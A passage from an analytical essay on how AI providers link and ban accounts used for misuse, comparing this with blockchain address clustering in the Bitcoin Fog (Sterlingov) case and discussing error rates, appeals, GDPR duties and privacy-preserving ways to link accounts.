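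Even if accounts aren't linked, a false positive rate of 0.1% would block 200 requests a day for a company that sends 200,000 harmless ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that a customer may have to pay for a blocked request even though the model gave no answer. Accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier also face stricter limits. A relay with many honest users could face these limits sooner than a single user would because it sends more requests.

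Anthropic loses revenue when it bans paying customers, which gives it some reason to avoid careless bans, especially of large customers. This incentive is weaker for free or inexpensive accounts, because losing one costs the company little.

### Missed networks and mistaken links

Anthropic says its September report contains the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical misuse. The report is therefore a poor sample for estimating how often linking succeeds, because it can't include networks that avoided detection and probably leaves out small, ordinary ones. The number of banned accounts doesn't measure this either, since the number could rise because a provider caught more abusers or because it wrongly banned more users.

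Two providers could estimate how many networks they miss by comparing independent investigations. Suppose one finds 60 networks that attack both providers, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second provider has found half of the first one's networks, which suggests that its 50 are about half of the total. There would then be around 100 networks, and the two providers together would have found 80 of them.

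This estimate assumes that every network is equally easy to find and that neither provider helped the other. If they had shared indicators while investigating, 48 networks might appear on both lists. The same calculation would then give a total of 62.5, barely more than the 62 they had found between them, which would make it look as if they had missed almost none. To keep their lists independent, providers would need to set aside some investigations in which they compared results only at the end.

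Wrong merges are just as hard to count. Neither of Anthropic's reports on distillation campaigns gives the number of ban appeals or restored accounts. Even those numbers would be incomplete, because an innocent customer of a reseller may be unable to appeal without knowing which upstream account Anthropic banned. An independent review of a random sample of banned accounts would give a better estimate.

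Outsiders can check some claims when an operation leaves public traces. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news websites to one operator account, which it traced to a French advertising agency. The sites shared hosting, and the operator registered their domains within ten weeks, so other researchers can examine the connection between them. In another case, the group All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, and the group's reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

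Distillation leaves little evidence outside the provider's logs. An auditor could examine those logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rates, which would reveal little to the accounts' operators. Until someone does this, outsiders cannot know how many of the accounts in these reports belonged to the organisations the providers named.

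## What courts and privacy law ask of a cluster

Outsiders rarely get to test a company's clustering, but the defence in *United States v. Sterlingov* spent months trying to do so. The US government accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed its customers' coins to hide where they came from. The government's experts used Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing program, to group more than 900,000 addresses as Bitcoin Fog's. Sterlingov said he had only been a customer.

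The case therefore raised questions of both clustering (which addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog) and attribution (who ran it). Even a perfect cluster couldn't have shown who ran the service, because a mixer's customers and its operator may both send it money. For example, Kappos and colleagues traced coins from an exchange account associated with Sterlingov to a deposit into Bitcoin Fog, but either a customer or the operator could have made that deposit.

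### The challenge to Reactor

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be "the product of reliable principles and methods". Judges usually consider four factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision: testing, peer review, the known or potential error rate, and acceptance among scientists in the field. *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024) explains that a December 2023 amendment was meant to stop courts from applying the rule too loosely. The side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The committee behind the amendment wrote that judges should receive an estimate of the error rate where possible.

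Sterlingov's lawyers called Reactor "junk science" and said it had not been peer reviewed and had no known error rate. Their expert Jonelle Still, from the rival company CipherTrace, called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable", according to Fortune (2024), and pointed out that no standards body oversees such companies.

Judge Randolph Moss explained why he rejected the challenge in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024). He agreed that some of Reactor's rules had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis keeps no central record of its error rate. But he found substantial evidence that the software was "highly reliable" and, if anything, conservative. The table lists the main evidence about its accuracy, as described by Schwinger and Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024).

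| Evidence | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperating defendant reviewed clustered addresses | 99.9146% were right | How accurate other clusters are |
| The FBI made undercover transactions with Bitcoin Fog and identified five of its addresses by hand | Reactor had four of the five | Whether the cluster also contained strangers' addresses |
| Two experts described their daily use of Reactor | One knew of no false positive | Mistakes that nobody had checked for |
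| Another company's software and the defence's expert analysed the same activity | The results were similar | Mistakes that the methods share |

If the 99.9146% figure held for the Bitcoin Fog cluster, about 770 of its 900,000 addresses would belong to someone else. That low error rate is in line with what Lubbertsen and colleagues later found for three seized services, but one defendant's review is a weak basis for estimating errors in a different cluster.

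The undercover transactions are even weaker evidence about false merges. All five addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog, so the test could show that Reactor had missed an address but not that it had wrongly added one that belonged to someone else. The test is also weak evidence about missed addresses, because finding four out of five is compatible with a true detection rate from about 28% to more than 99%.

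Moss also relied on wide academic approval of the common-input rule, which Still herself called "highly reliable". Still objected mainly to Reactor's second rule, which groups addresses by a service's characteristic behaviour and which she called "error-prone". Moss doubted this criticism because Still's employer was developing its own version of the rule. That is a fair reason for caution, but one of the government's two experts worked for Chainalysis, which had at least as much at stake. A separate error rate for each rule would have helped more than either company's opinion, because the academic support for the common-input rule doesn't cover the behavioural one.

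### What the defence could inspect

The defence did get some information about how Reactor works. Accounting Today's *Wall Street-backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial* reports that the judge delayed the trial so Sterlingov could review confidential Chainalysis data. The government also gave the defence a more detailed account of the behavioural rules at the court's urging, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows*, an essay critical of the prosecution, says the court refused access to Reactor's source code.

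Moss noted that anyone could check a cluster using the public blockchain, "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". This works well for the common-input rule, which an opposing expert can apply without seeing Chainalysis's code. The behavioural rule is harder to check, because the expert also needs to know which features Chainalysis used and how often unrelated services share them.

The ruling only allowed the jury to hear the evidence, and the defence could still challenge Reactor at trial. The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and the court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. Prosecutors also relied on items found in his possession, forum posts, network addresses and tracing by hand, so we can't infer from the verdict how accurate the jurors thought the cluster was.

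### The appeal and the missing baseline

The appeal partly concerned the kind of account linking an AI provider does. Logins to an account in Sterlingov's name at Liberty Reserve, a now-closed payment service, came from the same network address as logins to accounts that dealt with Bitcoin Fog. Experts have argued that the address probably belonged to a VPN, which sends many customers' traffic through shared addresses.

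L33tz and Baydakova report in *Sterlingov Appeal* that, at the hearing in May 2026, an appeal judge asked why the government's expert had called it "likely" that the logins came from one user. The prosecutor answered that some were only a minute apart. In one case, a login to a Bitcoin Fog account came between two logins to Sterlingov's own account, which the prosecutor called "sandwiching". The judge replied that "likely" requires some baseline for how often this would happen by chance, and that the expert had given none.

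Logins "a minute apart" could be weak or strong evidence, depending on how busy the shared VPN address was. Suppose other people sign in to these financial services through that address once every ten minutes on average, at random times. The chance that at least one of them signs in within a minute before or after a particular login is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. If they sign in only once a day on average, the chance is about 0.14%. An investigator who checks 50 of a suspect's logins would almost certainly find at least one coincidence at the first rate, but would have only about a 7% chance of finding one at the second.

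In September 2026, the appeals court upheld the conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the mixer sufficiently reliable. An AI provider could still use the judge's question to test its own investigators, since it can count from its logs how often unrelated customers share an address within a minute.

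### Suspicion, seizure and proof

Other US courts have mostly accepted blockchain experts, but not every ruling concerns the accuracy of a clustering method. Schwinger describes a case in which the defendant didn't dispute that an Ethereum address was his, so the expert only had to read its transactions correctly. In another, a judge excluded an expert for insufficient experience because he couldn't name any blockchain tool he had used professionally.

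Clusters can also affect people long before a trial. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) explains that it is often most useful for police to learn that a cluster belongs to an exchange, because they can then ask the exchange for customer data. In the US, a search warrant requires only "probable cause", and the evidence for it doesn't have to meet the standard for expert testimony at trial.

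Müller and colleagues warn that the common-input rule is unevenly reliable, and they apply this warning to suspicion, seizure and proof at trial. The rule's low scores for some services don't mean that Reactor's Bitcoin Fog cluster was wrong, since Reactor also uses other rules. But they do mean a court needs evidence about the kind of service in the case, not just an average. An AI provider's actions can be divided into categories similar to suspicion, seizure and proof at trial.

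| Use of a cluster in a criminal case | Nearest action by an AI provider | How a mistake might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion that leads police to request records | Closer review of linked accounts | The additional records show separate owners |
| Seizure of assets before trial | Temporary suspension | The owner contests it, though the delay may already have done harm |
| Proof at trial | Permanent ban | The customer appeals |

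### A ban has no opposing expert

An AI provider that bans a cluster makes a private decision under its terms of service. It doesn't need a judge's approval, and its investigators don't have to defend their method to an expert working for the customer. This is partly unavoidable, because a provider bans far more accounts than courts could hear cases about, and a fraudster could do a lot of damage before a hearing.

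Anthropic and OpenAI both let banned customers appeal, but each company reviews its own decisions. A designer who doesn't know that a shared office network led to the ban might send samples of honest work instead of useful evidence, such as a lease or a list of the other tenants.

Appeal totals are also a poor measure of wrongful bans. Suppose a provider wrongly bans 1,000 people because of false links, 100 of them appeal, and reviewers restore 60 accounts. If 5,000 abusers also appeal and all fail, only about 1.2% of appeals succeed. The provider might conclude that it rarely makes mistakes, even though 940 innocent people remain banned. To learn how often links are wrong, it would also have to recheck bans that nobody appealed.

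The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to explain account suspensions and say whether they used automation. Larger online platforms must also have qualified staff supervise how they handle complaints. The law was written mainly for services that store or publish users' content, so it is less clear how far these duties apply to a chatbot or a model API.

### When a correct link does harm

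Someone can lose an account because of a false link, but a correct link can also harm them. Suppose Ines has three AI accounts. Her employer pays for one, she uses another to ask about a hereditary illness, and she uses the third as a volunteer for a political party. She keeps them separate on purpose, but signs in to all three from the same laptop. If the provider links them, its records connect her job, her health and her politics, and a more accurate method wouldn't prevent this because the link is correct.

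Linking AI accounts joins private conversations with payment and device records that customers gave the provider for other reasons. Blockchain clustering can also be intrusive, but it reuses public records.

The provider can also delete a link between accounts, restrict who sees it or avoid making it, whereas nobody can remove an old payment from Bitcoin's ledger or stop a stranger from clustering it. If Ines's political account sends spam, for example, an investigator may need to know whether her other accounts send it too, but can find out without reading her medical questions or telling her employer about the third account.

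### What European data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person and can apply to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. Network addresses, device identifiers and account links can all be personal data. Blockchain addresses can be too, even though they are public, because publication alone doesn't remove the law's protection.

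A company must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Ines gave her card number to pay a bill. If the provider also wants to use it to find linked accounts, it should tell her when it collects the number, or be able to show that the new use is compatible with the original one. The GDPR recognises fraud prevention as a possible legitimate interest, but the company must still weigh this against the customer's rights. If it links accounts to investigate fraud, its sales team shouldn't later use those links to find people with several subscriptions.

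Privacy law also requires data minimisation, which means a provider may use only the data its purpose requires. This favours searches that start from a known abusive account over comparisons of every customer with every other. Such searches would also produce fewer false links, because a link is much more likely to be true when the search starts from a known abuser.

Conversations need particular care because the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, political opinions and some other subjects. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this can include data that reveals such facts only indirectly. A company can't use this data on the basis of legitimate interest alone. A method that compares the content of conversations is therefore probably harder to justify than one that compares payment cards.

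**Automated decisions.** The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them under a contract or with consent, the person must be able to ask for human intervention and contest the result. Losing a free account might not be a significant enough effect, but losing access that a business depends on could be.

A decision may still fall under this rule even if a human nominally checks it. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over alleged fraud, because it found the human role in those decisions largely symbolic. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a score that estimates how likely two accounts are to share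 a controller could count as an automated decision if reviewers almost always follow it.

The same court ruled in 2025 that people affected by such decisions can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. If the company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. This resembles the compromise over Reactor, where the defence received confidential details that the public did not. This arrangement could also suit a provider that worries about teaching abusers how its detection works.

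In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to parts of the GDPR, including the rule on automated decisions, so some of these duties may become lighter.

### Passing indicators to other companies

If the indicators that Anthropic and other providers share relate to identifiable people, each company that receives them needs its own legal basis for using them. It may also have to tell those people that it has their data, unless an exception applies, for example because telling them would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data. European law also sets conditions on sending personal data to many countries outside the EU.

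The GDPR has even stricter rules for data about criminal offences. Recording that "this card belongs to a fraudster" may be an allegation of crime. It is easier to justify recording that "this card paid for an account that broke our terms", which describes a customer relationship and is usually closer to what the provider knows.

The GDPR generally requires a company that corrects or deletes personal data to tell everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Suppose a provider shares Ines's device identifier with four companies and later learns that the link to a spam campaign was wrong. Restoring her account with that provider won't help her at the other four companies if they keep the old entry. The provider therefore needs to record who received each link and give the link an expiry date in case a correction doesn't arrive.

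Anthropic gives the actors it investigates internal labels such as "GTG-20006". A label lets investigators discuss a group without naming anyone, but other details can still identify its members. For example, Anthropic's published account of GTG-20006 includes an online handle. A provider that wants to warn others about a server could leave out such details.

A provider may have accepted a link between accounts because the evidence was good enough for a temporary suspension, but once the police have the link, it could support a search or an arrest. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* warns that wrong clusters can lead to false convictions as well as missed ones. The provider should therefore give the police the evidence for the link and the reasons to doubt it, along with its conclusion.

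### The case for keeping records

A provider that deletes everything immediately can't recognise a campaign that returns a month later, or check an account's history when a new clue appears. Abusers therefore have good reason to look for services that keep no records, like the partner services through which the life-science platform's users kept reaching Claude.

Many honest customers also have good reasons to want no records kept, such as protecting patients' details or unpublished designs. Data that a provider keeps can leak, and a court can order the provider to keep more than it promised. In May 2025, for example, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The order ended that September, but users who had deleted their conversations could not have known beforehand that OpenAI would keep them.

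A provider could offer zero retention of content to customers whose identity and intended use it has checked, while keeping billing records and request counts. Those records would show who is responsible for an account and whether its usage suddenly rises, but not what the requests contain. A reseller could still pass the check and then misuse the account, so the provider would need to be able to withdraw zero retention.

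### Who identity checks leave out

Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive and give investigators a name to start from. But they exclude people who lack the right documents, and they may deter dissidents, abuse victims and others with a good reason to stay anonymous. If a provider with a million honest customers demanded documents from everyone and 2% couldn't or wouldn't comply, 20,000 people would lose access. If it asked only the 5,000 honest customers whose accounts looked suspicious, the same rate would exclude 100.

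Targeted checks are biased against people who use VPNs or shared connections, because they look suspicious more often. Determined abusers can also pay other people to pass the check for them, in which case the verified name belongs to whoever sold the account.

L33tz and Baydakova report a related complaint from Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, who says investigators focused on Sterlingov because he had registered at Mt. Gox in his real name when this wasn't required, and "his was the only name they could find". The concern is reasonable in general, because when most accounts in a cluster are anonymous, the one with a real name will attract attention even if its owner played only a small part. In this case, though, Ekeland is an advocate for his client, and the courts accepted the government's evidence.

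Researchers have proposed "personhood credentials" as a way to limit accounts without collecting names. A trusted issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. That person can then use cryptography to prove to a provider that they have a credential without revealing which one. The provider can still see if they try to register twice. This would make it harder for one person to open many accounts, but people could sell or lend their credentials, and people the issuer can't verify would still be left out.

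### Linking accounts with less exposure

**Hashed identifiers.** A hash function turns a card number or network address into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, so matching two records doesn't require storing the original value. Hashing offers little protection when there are few possible inputs, because someone can hash them all and look for a match. A modern graphics card can do this within seconds for the roughly 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, the older and still common type of network address.

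Adding a key to the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this, as long as the key stays secret. Two companies that want to compare records would need to share a key or use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries both lists contain. Neither approach makes a link more accurate, because if 500 customers share a reseller's server, their records all contain the same hashed address.

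Hashing doesn't necessarily take data outside the GDPR. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that whether such data is personal for a recipient can depend on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the person. A provider can clearly identify the person if it can match a hashed email address to its own customer list.

A provider could delete most conversations after a few weeks and keep card or device hashes for longer. This would let it recognise a returning abuser without storing everything its customers wrote. But if it also deletes the conversations behind a ban, neither the customer nor a reviewer can check the decision. It would be better to keep the evidence for a ban until the appeal period ends, and to delete other conversations on schedule.

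**Aggregate analysis.** Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024. It uses Claude to summarise conversations and group them by topic. It leaves out private details and drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, so analysts can see general patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic reported that Clio helped it find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

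Clio can help analysts notice a campaign, but it doesn't show who controls the accounts. Its rule of dropping small groups may also hide an actor with only a few accounts. Once analysts find a suspicious pattern, they have to return to individual accounts before they can ban anyone, which gives up much of the privacy that aggregation provided. Clio reduces the number of people investigators look at closely, but those people still need the same safeguards.

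**Human review.** Before a cluster-wide ban, reviewers need to see the evidence for each link, not just a score and a recommended action. One reviewer could try to show that the accounts have different controllers, as Still did for Sterlingov. That reviewer should start with any link that joins two otherwise separate groups, and should be able to check how many unrelated customers share each signal.

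Such a review takes time, so a provider might suspend accounts that are doing serious harm and leave the others open while it checks them. If reviewers find that accounts are linked only by a shared reseller, they can remove the link and keep any bans supported by other evidence. They should record their reasons so someone else can decide an appeal without relying on the first reviewer's judgment.
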